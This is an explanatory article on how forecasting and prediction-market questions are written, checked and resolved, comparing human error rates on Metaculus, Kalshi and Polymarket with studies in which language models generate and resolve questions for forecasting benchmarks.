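# Can AI Systems Reliably Write and Adjudicate Questions about Real-World Outcomes?

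## How a question about the world is written and settled

A forecasting question asks about an event whose outcome nobody yet knows, in words precise enough that people can later agree on what happened. Forecasting platforms put such questions to the public and score the probabilities people give. Prediction markets sell contracts on them, which typically pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. AI researchers use them to build benchmarks (standard tests), because no model can have memorised the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Someone must write each question, check that it does not repeat another, and rule on how it turned out. That ruling is called the question's resolution, and whoever makes it is the resolver.

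People used to do all the work of writing and settling questions. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of it on live platforms and nearly all of it in some research projects. How far to trust them with it depends on what the work involves, which is much more than looking up an answer.

### The parts of a question

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write and resolve 1,499 questions about late 2025. One question was whether the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs American sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its main sanctions list between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Only names added under Executive Order 13224, on terrorism, or 14059, on the drug trade, would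 count. The United States blocks the property of anyone on the list and generally forbids Americans to deal with them (OFAC, 2025).

All of that fits in the question's title. Below the title are a background section, which describes the situation on the day of writing, and the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes or No. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the criteria override the background if they conflict. The criteria set the dates, including a time zone. The OFAC question uses UTC, so a name added at 8 p.m. in Washington on 31 December would be too late to count. The criteria should also identify a source of record, the publication or dataset that decides the answer. For this question, the natural choice is OFAC's website, where notices such as OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026) list each new name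 with details like date of birth.

A question's exact terms can decide how it resolves. On 19 December 2025, well inside the window, OFAC added seven people associated with the government of Nicolás Maduro (OFAC, *Venezuela-related Designations; Issuance of Venezuela-related General License*, 2025). OFAC acted under Executive Order 13850, so none of the seven counts on that basis, even though seven is more than five and the headline includes "Venezuela-related". Eight days earlier, an OFAC bulletin (2025) had listed counter-narcotics designations and Venezuela-related designations under separate headings. The names that count may therefore be under the counter-narcotics heading, and a careful resolver has to check each entry's legal basis and its tie to Venezuela. The AI agents that Bosse and colleagues first set to the task got this question wrong.

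### From draft to ruling

Most questions start as something vaguer, such as "Will Washington get tougher on Venezuela?" The writer must turn the vague idea into something a stranger could check. The drafting instructions that Bosse and colleagues gave their models recommend picking one measurable piece of a larger event, such as whether either of two countries will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether they will go to war. The narrower question can mislead anyone who reads only its title. For example, a question about sanctions under a particular executive order would correctly resolve No even if OFAC sanctioned a hundred Venezuelan officials under a different order. The same instructions warn against relying on a source that may never appear, such as a one-off consultancy report containing the needed figure.

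The next step is review. On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Review includes a check for duplicates, which is hard because two questions with no words in common can depend on the same event, while two nearly identical ones can differ in a date that matters. A missed duplicate splits forecasters' attention on a platform, and in a benchmark it counts one event twice, so the test contains less evidence than its size suggests.

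Forecasters tend to find a question's flaws once it opens. Sometimes the event has already happened. Metaculus had to cancel a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, because Facebook already had one and the question's author had not known. Administrators can also clarify unclear wording, but a clarification that changes the meaning penalises everyone who had reasonably read the question differently. Metaculus therefore prefers to issue clarifications early, before many people have forecast.

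Forecasting ends on the closing date. If OFAC had added a fifth qualifying name on 20 November, later forecasts would only have copied the news. In such cases, Metaculus moderators can move the effective closing time back to a point when the answer was still uncertain.

Then someone proposes an answer. This can be Yes as soon as the fifth name appears, but a No usually has to wait until the window ends, and the resolver must establish that something did not happen. A lack of press coverage is good evidence that a major event did not happen, since, as Bosse and colleagues point out, everyone would hear about an American attack on Greenland, but it is very weak evidence about five entries in a sanctions database. The source of record can also fail, as when a US government shutdown stopped the collection of data needed to settle one of their questions.

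The last step is a final ruling or an annulment, which cancels a question that nobody can settle fairly. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Metaculus scores neither, and "annulment" below refers to both. Even a final ruling can change, since Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question after discovering a mistake.

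### Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket

Platforms differ widely in who decides how a question resolves. On Metaculus, only staff administrators can resolve public questions, and they follow the written criteria as closely as a reasonable reading allows, treating them as "akin to a legal contract". If a source is outdated or unavailable, they look for a working equivalent unless the criteria forbid it. Users can object in the comments, but an objection first raised after a question closes must meet a higher standard of evidence. For a few questions that it considers potentially among the most important 1%, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group whose judgement determines the resolution.

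Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange, and real money depends on its rulings. Each contract names a source of record, which Kalshi calls a "source agency", and sometimes a ranked list of them. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a template for sports contracts, ranks the sport's governing body first and broadcasters and news agencies lower, and it excludes later revisions to a result. After a contract expires, staff compare the source with the contract's terms. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive.

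If Kalshi's staff have doubts before paying out, the company can refer the case to its Outcome Review Committee. Only the company can start such a review. Under the January 2025 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of whom must be "public directors" (board members independent of the company). It has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. Kalshi may also replace the source agency or move the expiration date after trading has begun, provided it announces the change.

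Kalshi has an unusual rule for questions that nobody can settle, which lets it pay traders according to the last traded price. If a contract last sold at $0.10, those who bet on Yes may receive ten cents and those who bet on No ninety. If that price looks unfair, the committee divides the money. Early in 2026 Kalshi applied a similar provision to an Iran contract with about $21.7 million in trading volume, paying out at the last price before a death. After a backlash it moved to write the practice into its general rules, as DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reported. The arrangement is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but everyone has to trust one company, a weakness noted in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

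Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, uses an outside system called UMA to settle most of its questions. UMA is an optimistic oracle, meaning that it accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. Polymarket's documentation describes the procedure.

1. A proposer picks an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is wrong or premature.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands.
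3. A first dispute leads to a fresh proposal and another two-hour window.
4. A second dispute sends the case to the holders of UMA's digital token. They debate it online for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about two days.

According to UMA (2025), fewer than 2% of proposals are disputed, usually over timing. A disputed case takes four to six days in all. Holders can vote Yes, No, an even split or "too early". Kota describes a two-stage vote in which holders first commit to a hidden choice and later reveal it, which stops them from copying one another. Kota also says the system fines those who vote incorrectly, which means against the winning side, since no higher authority supplies the right answer.

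Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict proposals on chosen markets to an approved list, which held 177 addresses that November, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose an answer. Disputing remains open to everyone, as UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) stresses. This openness is necessary because an optimistic oracle relies on people to catch errors, and a wrong answer that nobody notices for two hours becomes the official one.

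Some Polymarket questions can be settled without judgement. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down over an hour resolve by comparing two average prices from an automatic data feed, which doesn't require a language model. Questions that someone has to settle by reading are more interesting.

### Forecasting and resolution

Language models perform two tasks on the same questions. As forecasters, they estimate how likely an event is, and as resolvers, they decide whether it happened under the question's rules. A forecaster that gave 70% to an event that didn't occur may not have made a mistake, and only a long record can show whether its forecasts are good. A resolver that rules Yes when the answer was No is wrong. Kota compares resolution to fact verification, in which a system finds evidence for a claim and then judges whether the evidence supports it.

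That comparison covers half the job. The other half is like reading a contract. For example, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The dispute was over whether the outfit was a suit, since it had no tie and was not a matching set, and no further fact about what he wore would have settled it. Over $200 million was traded on the question, both answers were disputed, and the token holders ruled No.

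An AI resolver can also confuse forecasting an outcome with ruling on it. Suppose a model searches for new sanctions, finds none, and answers No because such sanctions are rarely added. It has presented a forecast as a ruling. The answer will often be right, which makes the mistake hard to spot.

### Measuring the work, and the case for automating it

Researchers usually report a resolver's accuracy, the share of its rulings that match independently verified answers. When no such answers exist, they report an agreement rate, the share that match the platform's own rulings. The difference matters because if a platform gets 2% of questions wrong, a perfect resolver will agree with it 98% of the time, while a resolver that repeats the platform's errors will score 100%.

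Both figures need to be compared with the base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes. About 29% of the questions in the set from Bosse and colleagues resolved Yes, so a program that always answered No would have been right about 70% of the time. A low annulment rate (the share of questions cancelled) may mean either that the questions were good or that the resolver rarely cancels broken ones.

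Most of these figures come from samples, so they have confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for the true rate. For example, if a sample of 100 contains four errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8% by the method that Bosse and colleagues use. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for errors in the reference answers.

Forecasts need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score:

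Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

The formula also shows why AI researchers want so many questions. If each event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. Chance affects the scores on individual questions far more than this difference does, so it takes roughly 340 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Comparing several models across several topics soon requires thousands of questions.

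Markets face a similar problem of volume. By late October 2025, Wen and colleagues could retrieve 140,582 events from Polymarket's records. Bosse and colleagues timed careful human resolution at an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that pace, one person would need about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, to resolve each of their own 1,499 questions once.

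## How often human writers and moderators get it wrong

Saving time is a good reason to give this work to language models only if they don't make many more mistakes than people do. It is hard to find out how many mistakes people make, because no platform appears to publish a human error rate for either writing or resolving questions. The available figures are mainly counts of questions that Metaculus cancelled and of answers that somebody challenged on Polymarket. These counts are not error rates, although people sometimes treat them that way.

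### Cancelled questions

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8% but give no source for the figure. In a tournament for AI forecasters that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions it launched, or 9.2%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 6.5% to 12.8%, so the two figures are compatible.

The annulments were unevenly spread. Ten professional forecasters also answered 100 of the questions, which Metaculus drew more or less at random from each week's upcoming list. Only one of those 100 was annulled as too ambiguous, while 29 of the other 227 were annulled, a rate of 12.8%. If annulments had fallen at random across all 327 questions, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 tries.

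The most likely explanation is that people were reading the shared questions. The professionals had three days with each one and could discuss it in the comments, whereas the bot-only questions were open for 90 minutes. If a reader spots a flaw early, moderators have a chance to fix it. Metaculus may also have taken more care over questions that its professionals would see. Either way, the human baseline for question writing seems to depend heavily on how much checking a draft gets, which a single figure such as 8% doesn't show.

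Not every annulment is the writer's fault. An agency may change its methods or stop publishing, which few writers could foresee. Some annulments are deliberate. Metaculus lets users pair two conditional questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today and whether it will rain tomorrow if it doesn't rain today. It automatically annuls the question whose condition isn't met, so counting every annulment as an error would make its writers look much worse than they are.

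An annulment rate can also understate how many questions are flawed, because a badly worded question often resolves anyway. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that a third of the AI-related questions on Metaculus are significantly ambiguous, meaning that the unclear wording would move Pfau's own forecast by more than ten percentage points. For Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, Pfau guessed two-thirds. These are one forecaster's impressions, not counts, but a third could be consistent with an annulment rate of 8%. Many questions about AI benchmarks, for instance, do not specify whether a model may search the web, but if a model passes without searching, the question can be resolved anyway.

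Polymarket has no comparable figure, partly because it handles broken questions differently. It opened one market later than intended, on whether the Supreme Court would unblock the Alien Enemies Act, and by then the market could no longer resolve Yes. According to Polymarket Guide's *Refunds*, Polymarket reimbursed traders for losses from before it announced the problem. Sometimes the market's format is at fault. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of Polymarket trading, gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners but Polymarket could mark only one outcome as true.

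### Where the 98.2% comes from

A figure often quoted for human accuracy in resolving questions is 98.2%. It comes from a June 2025 page where UMA introduced an experimental AI proposer and gave 98.2% as the human standard for the AI to reach. UMA calls it the "remarkable track record" of its human voters.

The 98.2% figure is the share of proposed answers that nobody disputed. UMA's voters rule only on disputed answers, so the figure cannot measure their accuracy. It would equal the proposers' accuracy only if other users had challenged every wrong answer and no right ones. UMA also says that more than 80% of disputes object that the proposer answered too early, and that only 0.4% of proposals face a challenge to the answer itself.

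Other published dispute rates differ, mostly because they measure different things. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 they retrieved from Polymarket in October 2025. Polymarket told Barron's (2026) that 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote over the previous 12 months.

| Rate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Proposals that someone disputed, as of June 2025 | UMA |
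| About 1.5% | Proposals that someone disputed | Kota |
| About 1.3% | Proposals that someone disputed, as of August 2025 | UMA |
| 0.4% | Proposals disputed over the answer, not the timing | UMA |
| 0.4% | Polymarket events with a dispute, out of all events including open ones | Wen and colleagues |
| 0.21% | Polymarket markets that went to a token-holder vote | Barron's, quoting Polymarket |

The two 0.4% figures match by coincidence. Wen and colleagues' rate is lower because they included markets that were still trading, which nobody had yet had reason to dispute. Only 259 of their 558 disputed events had reached a final resolution. The number of disputes has since grown. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (May 2026) reported that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration since January, already more than in all of 2025. Polymarket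 was also growing, so the count does not show whether a larger share of markets was disputed.

UMA has also published figures closer to an accuracy rate. In August 2025, it reported that 37 proposers who qualified for Polymarket's approved list had been right 99.7% of the time over three months, compared with 85.8% for other proposers. The 37 made 96% of all proposals, so overall accuracy was about 99.1%.

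The 99.7% figure is probably not a good estimate of a careful human's accuracy. The 37 proposers qualified by scoring above 95% in the same three months, so the group's accuracy was bound to be high. UMA also appears to count a proposal as accurate when it matches the final settlement, which an undisputed proposal always does, even if it is wrong. Some of the proposers may also be bots, since Polymarket Guide, an online handbook for traders, says that bots submit many proposals.

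The gap between the groups probably reflects some difference in skill. After Polymarket began restricting proposals to approved addresses in September 2025, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% compared with August, according to UMA. Many of the earlier mistakes had come from newcomers. UMA says other users had encouraged some of these newcomers to propose, then disputed the proposals for profit, so a dispute rate includes some errors that people set up on purpose.

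### Why an undisputed answer can be wrong

On 5 July 2025, a Polymarket market on a baseball game between the Houston Astros and the Los Angeles Dodgers resolved to the Dodgers, although the Astros had won 18–1. The question was unambiguous and every major sports outlet had the right result, but nobody stopped the wrong answer in time. Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers* puts the losses at more than $217,000. Polymarket soon refunded the traders. Five weeks later, UMA still told readers that "incorrect proposals don't cause resolution errors".

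Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* points out that an optimistic oracle relies on someone being available to dispute a wrong proposal. That is a fair assumption for a presidential election but less so for one of thousands of small markets.

Dispute rates are hard to interpret because they can fall when users miss more of the wrong answers. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 proposals are wrong and that users challenge 80 of them. The dispute rate is 0.8%, and 20 wrong answers become final. If users then pay less attention and challenge only 40, the dispute rate falls to 0.4%, but 60 wrong answers become final.

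Disputes also sometimes overturn correct answers. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reported that in July 2025 UMA rejected a proposal on a NASCAR race as too early, even though the proposed result was correct. Whether this was a human error depends on whether the resolver's job is only to name the winner or also to do so at the right time.

Votes can also produce wrong answers. UMA claims that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a prediction market question reaches them. Polymarket, its biggest customer, disagreed in June 2024 over a market on whether Barron Trump was involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. "We firmly believe that UMA got this resolution wrong," Polymarket wrote. Another vote upheld a Yes on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal proposed by Donald Trump, although there was no mutual agreement, according to Web3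 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Voters can also have money on the outcome. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in about one in five disputes. When Barron's asked UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, about such potential conflicts, he said the votes in question had not changed the result. Even if he is right, token holders' rulings are a poor substitute for an independent answer key.

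### Reversals and second opinions

A ruling that a platform later overturned would be stronger evidence of human error than a dispute. Metaculus re-resolves some questions, but Metaculus, Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold do not appear to publish counts of overturned rulings. Such a count would need to separate corrected errors from changes that a question allowed for from the start. For example, an election question may resolve on the first call so that forecasters get quick feedback, then switch if the final tally differs.

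Polymarket's records would badly undercount errors because the company typically leaves the recorded resolution unchanged when it refunds traders. A researcher who uses old markets as an answer key will probably include some known mistakes, and a model that correctly names the winning team could be marked wrong.

Kalshi's errors are even harder to count from outside, because traders cannot force a formal review and so there is no public record of disputes. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, the Massachusetts attorney general has complained that Kalshi writes the contract rules, determines the basis for settlement and runs the whole process inside its own corporate structure. This complaint is about independence and does not establish that Kalshi's rulings are often wrong.

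The most useful evidence would come from two people resolving the same questions without seeing each other's answers. No published study appears to have done this. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully, but no second person repeated the work. They counted their AI system as wrong whenever it disagreed with the expert, which is a sensible default but leaves the expert's own error rate unknown.

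The nearest substitute is a case in which two platforms judged the same event. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on whether Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, and she danced onstage. Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe treats the split as a contract problem, in which one operator sees enough evidence to pay out and another sees an ambiguity that calls for discretion. This is only one case, involving two separately written contracts, and a famous dispute is a bad guide to how often people would disagree about ordinary questions.

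### How to compare people and AI fairly

Even a study without AI would help, because researchers could estimate a human error rate from how often two people disagree. If each person gets 2% of Yes/No questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 4% of questions. The estimate would be too low if both people tended to fall for the same misleading headline, so a full comparison also needs an independent answer key.

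To compare how well people and AI systems resolve questions, both should rule on the same questions with access to the same evidence. They should not see one another's answers, the platform's ruling or the market price, since a price of 99 cents reveals what traders think happened. At least some of the people should work without AI help. The expert hired by Bosse and colleagues used AI help, so the expert's rulings may not be fully independent of the kind of system being tested.

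Someone else then has to build the answer key from the sources of record, with plenty of time and the option of annulling a question. The key can't be a platform's own rulings, because that would make the platform right by definition. Wen and colleagues used UMA's final decisions as the key, which suited their aim of seeing whether AI could reproduce them, but that standard can't show how often UMA's voters are wrong or whether an AI system is more accurate.

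By UMA's figures, a random sample of 1,000 proposals would contain only about four with a serious challenge to the answer. Researchers would therefore need to include extra hard cases, then weight the results to reflect how rare those cases are. They should also report premature rulings separately from wrong ones, since an AI system could read evidence well but still rule too early.

A comparison of question writers would work similarly. People and AI systems would write questions about the same topics over the same period, and resolvers would resolve them all without knowing who wrote which. Both sets of drafts would have to receive the same amount of review, because Metaculus annulled so few of the questions it shared with professionals.

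The resolution study would need roughly 1,150 questions to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, assuming that people and AI make unrelated mistakes and that the researchers want the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each human resolver would need about 250 hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues recorded.

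## Experiments in which AI writes the questions

No published study appears to have made such a like-for-like comparison of human and AI question writers. The experiment by Bosse and colleagues comes closest. They estimated that about 4% of their AI-written questions needed annulment and compared this with 8% for Metaculus. They also described each step of the writing, so readers can see what the 4% depends on.

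### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The process began with 2,500 "seeds", texts that give a model something to write about. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves, choose topics too broad to settle, or drift away from current facts.

For each seed, an AI agent (a language model that can search the web and read pages over many steps) proposed up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. Bosse and colleagues told the agent to look for events with a probability between 5% and 95%, on which two good forecasters could reasonably differ by 20 percentage points. They also told it to avoid questions answerable by looking up a market price.

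Web search was essential at this step. In earlier trials without it, models tended to write plausible questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already slipped to 2026. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so without search it treats an old launch date as current. A second model without search would probably miss the problem too, because the wording is fine. Models without search also invented sources of record. A model can describe a convincing data page that doesn't exist, based on what statistical agencies usually publish, and the question looks complete until someone tries to resolve it.

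A second agent then researched each rough question and rewrote it in full, with a background section and resolution criteria. It had to define every important term, give a start date and a deadline, and state the current value of any number in the question. It could also move a numerical threshold to where the outcome seemed most uncertain, ideally so that a reasonable forecast would fall between 30% and 70%.

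Next came four separate checks, each by its own web-research agent.

| Check | What the agent had to judge | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgement would improve a forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether ten people reading the question and its source would broadly agree on the answer | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could settle the question, after trying to open the source | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
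| Triviality | How likely the event was | Between 2% and 98%, but never applied |

Bosse and colleagues dropped the triviality rule because few questions fell outside its limits. The other three checks and a duplicate filter left 1,499 questions, about one in nine drafts.

Writing questions this way is expensive. If every draft went through all four checks, the system ran nearly 50 agents for each question it kept. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by the company where the researchers work, acknowledges the expense but says it is far below the cost of expert-level forecasts on the same questions. The design relies on the idea that judging a question is easier than writing a good one, so a system can tolerate mediocre drafts if its checks are strict.

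### How good the surviving questions were

The expert forecaster who resolved a random sample of 100 questions decided that three should be annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. One was the question that the US government shutdown spoiled. The other two were writing errors, because the sources their criteria allowed did not publish the required data. Both had passed the resolvability check, which was supposed to catch this fault.

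Three in 100 is 3%, but the published estimate is 3.9%. Bosse and colleagues assumed that, before they saw any data, every possible annulment rate was equally likely. In practice this adds one annulled question and one sound question to the sample:

(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

Bosse and colleagues also asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The forecasters gave 25 questions (16.8%) a "soft reject", meaning that the question could resolve but was trivial or uninteresting, and 12 (8.1%) a "hard reject", meaning that it was ambiguous or flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. They accepted the other 112 (75.2%). The paper gives this number as 122, which must be a misprint, because 112 matches both the total of 149 and the reported percentage.

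The hard-reject rate is about twice the estimated annulment rate, probably because many flawed questions resolve anyway. For example, if a question doesn't define a "meeting" between two leaders, nobody will notice the flaw if both leaders stay in their own capitals. However, the sample is small (12 out of 149), with an interval of roughly 5% to 14%.

### Did the system beat Metaculus?

Bosse and colleagues conclude that their system "matches or exceeds human-curated question quality". "Matches" is easier to defend than "exceeds", because their interval for the annulment rate barely includes Metaculus's 8%. If the true rate had been 8%, a sample of 100 would have contained three or fewer annulments about 4% of the time. The result therefore suggests a lower rate than Metaculus's but doesn't establish it. A sample of about 300 would probably have been large enough to do so, and would have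 taken about 65 hours of the expert's time.

The choice of comparison matters more than the sample size. In the early 2026 Metaculus tournament, moderators annulled 9.2% of all questions but only one of the 100 that professional forecasters also answered. The AI system did better than the 9.2% rate but no better than the 1% rate. Its questions also had the advantage of all resolving within eleven weeks. Some Metaculus questions stay open for years, which gives a source more time to change its methods or disappear.

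The 4% figure covers only questions that survived heavy filtering. A model that wrote a single question, with no checks afterwards, would presumably do much worse. Metaculus moderators also choose among users' proposals, so comparing the published questions is reasonably fair. But nobody knows how many proposals the moderators reject, and the comparison can't show whether a model or a person writes better first drafts.

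The resolvability check kept only questions that an AI agent rated, with high confidence, as resolvable by a similar agent. This is sensible for a benchmark that AI will resolve, but it also removes many of the questions that would test an AI resolver hardest.

The models' scores are better evidence that the questions measure forecasting skill, because newer and larger models did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.179, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, while giving every question the same 29% chance would score about 0.207. Extra work also seemed to help. On a random sample of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received research and forecasts on three to five smaller, related questions. The extra research took place two days later, which could explain part of the gain.

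### Why so many answers were No

Of the 1,499 questions, 436 resolved Yes and 1,058 resolved No. About 30% of Yes/No questions on Metaculus also resolve Yes, so this imbalance is not in itself a defect. It is a little surprising, though, because the writing agent was aiming for probabilities between 30% and 70%. The forecasting models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, well above the 29% of events that happened. Both the models that wrote the questions and the models that answered them seem to have overestimated how much would happen in eleven weeks.

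Some questions ask whether a large institution will, within the next three months, do something it has announced it intends to do. Bosse and colleagues found that such questions "almost invariably resolve NO". Their examples include whether Canada Post and its union would ratify collective agreements by a given date, and whether the European Union would meet policy deadlines. News articles are full of announcements, so a system that generates questions from news will keep producing questions like these.

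A forecaster can do well on all of these questions by learning one rule, that institutions are slow. The rule is true and useful, but after the first few questions that test it, more of them add little information about the forecaster's skill. Nobody has published a count of these questions, so it's hard to say how much they affect the scores. A question writer could reduce the problem by setting deadlines that an institution could plausibly meet.

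### Templates over recurring data

A simpler method is to write a question template by hand and have a program fill in the details. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this method for most of its first question bank. One template is about whether a country will have more events of some kind, such as protests, in the 30 days before a given date than its recent 30-day average. Others are about whether a share price will rise, or whether a French weather station will be warmer on one day than on another. The remaining questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

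Templates avoid most of the faults described so far. The wording has already been tested, and a program can look up the answer in a maintained dataset without interpreting anything. Karger and colleagues could therefore update their question bank every night and release 1,000 questions every two weeks. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, only to sort questions by topic and remove poor ones. Each template question has eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years away. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) still describes the benchmark in the same terms.

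Template questions vary little. Of the 4,375 in the first bank, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest, and all of these used one of two sentence patterns. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, object that such questions test extrapolation of data series more than judgement about events, and that the benchmark is heavily skewed towards security and defence. The second criticism applies more to the bank than to the tests drawn from it, because Karger and colleagues take an equal number of questions from each source. The first criticism stands, because no template could have produced a question about whether Iran would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agents of Bosse and colleagues wrote.

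*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines the two approaches. For recurring events such as company earnings, an AI agent picks the release and a template turns it into a question, with a threshold fixed by a rule. One such question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The rule uses only earlier data, so the writer can't choose a threshold to fit a known result. For one-off events such as elections and product launches, an agent searches the news and writes the question itself.

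### Questions written from yesterday's news

Anyone who writes questions about the future has to wait for the answers. A quicker method is to have a model write a question from a news article about something that has already happened. The model phrases the question as if the outcome were still unknown and takes the answer from the article. Researchers can then backtest a model, which means asking it the question when its training data end before the event.

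*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used news articles to produce 2,621 resolved questions about July and August 2024. It also ran more than 500 human-written questions from Metaculus and Manifold through its automated verification step. Only 242 passed, though some of the rejected questions may have been usable.

In the largest effort, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions for both training and testing forecasters. They prefer open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, because a model can get a Yes/No question right half the time with bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. They had DeepSeek-V3 write three questions from each of 248,321 articles. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked whether each question was about the future and whether the article clearly gave one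 definite answer. It rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article did not settle the question. Further steps kept the best question per article, removed leaked answers, and dropped questions that had numerical answers or concerned older events.

Other groups soon reused the method. *QuantSightBench* (2026) adapted it to produce 1,000 questions with numerical answers, and *AlphaBet* (2026) reran it with newer models on articles from later months. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) filtered much more strictly, keeping only 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles.

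| Question set | Starting material | Questions kept | Written before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 14,073 drafts | 1,499 (11%) | Yes |
| Chandak and colleagues, training | 744,963 drafts | 52,183 (7%) | No |
| Chandak and colleagues, testing | 1,000 drafts | 302 (30%) | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Over 10,000 articles | 330 (3%) | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 292 drafts | 254 (87%) | No |

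These percentages are a poor measure of how well each AI writes questions. Chandak and colleagues still had 20% of their training drafts before they removed those with the wrong type of answer, so much of their loss came from their choice of format. Wang and colleagues kept far more than anyone else, partly because their method relies on templates and perhaps also because their checks were less strict. Their reviewing agent had no web search, so it could not open a source to see whether the data were there.

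### How a question can give away its answer

A question written after the event can contain clues that nobody forecasting beforehand would have had. Paleka and colleagues give an example from a set that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren generated from daily news. The question is whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Before November, a sensible forecaster would have put the chance near zero, but the question exists only because an article reported the body. A model that has worked out how the questions were made can therefore answer Yes without knowing anything about Detroit.

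This happens because news outlets mostly report things that occurred. They would report that schools closed in Nevada, but not that schools stayed open in Washington. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in the Dai set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit the estimate is subjective.

They also measured how accurately a model can answer from the clues alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on later ones. It had no news articles and no information about the outcomes of the later questions. On questions with four possible answers, where guessing would get 25% right, it got up to 80%. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the set with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55%. On Yes/No questions from Metaculus and Manifold, balanced so that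 guessing would get 50%, it got only 55% and 59%. Human-written questions apparently also contain clues, but much weaker ones.

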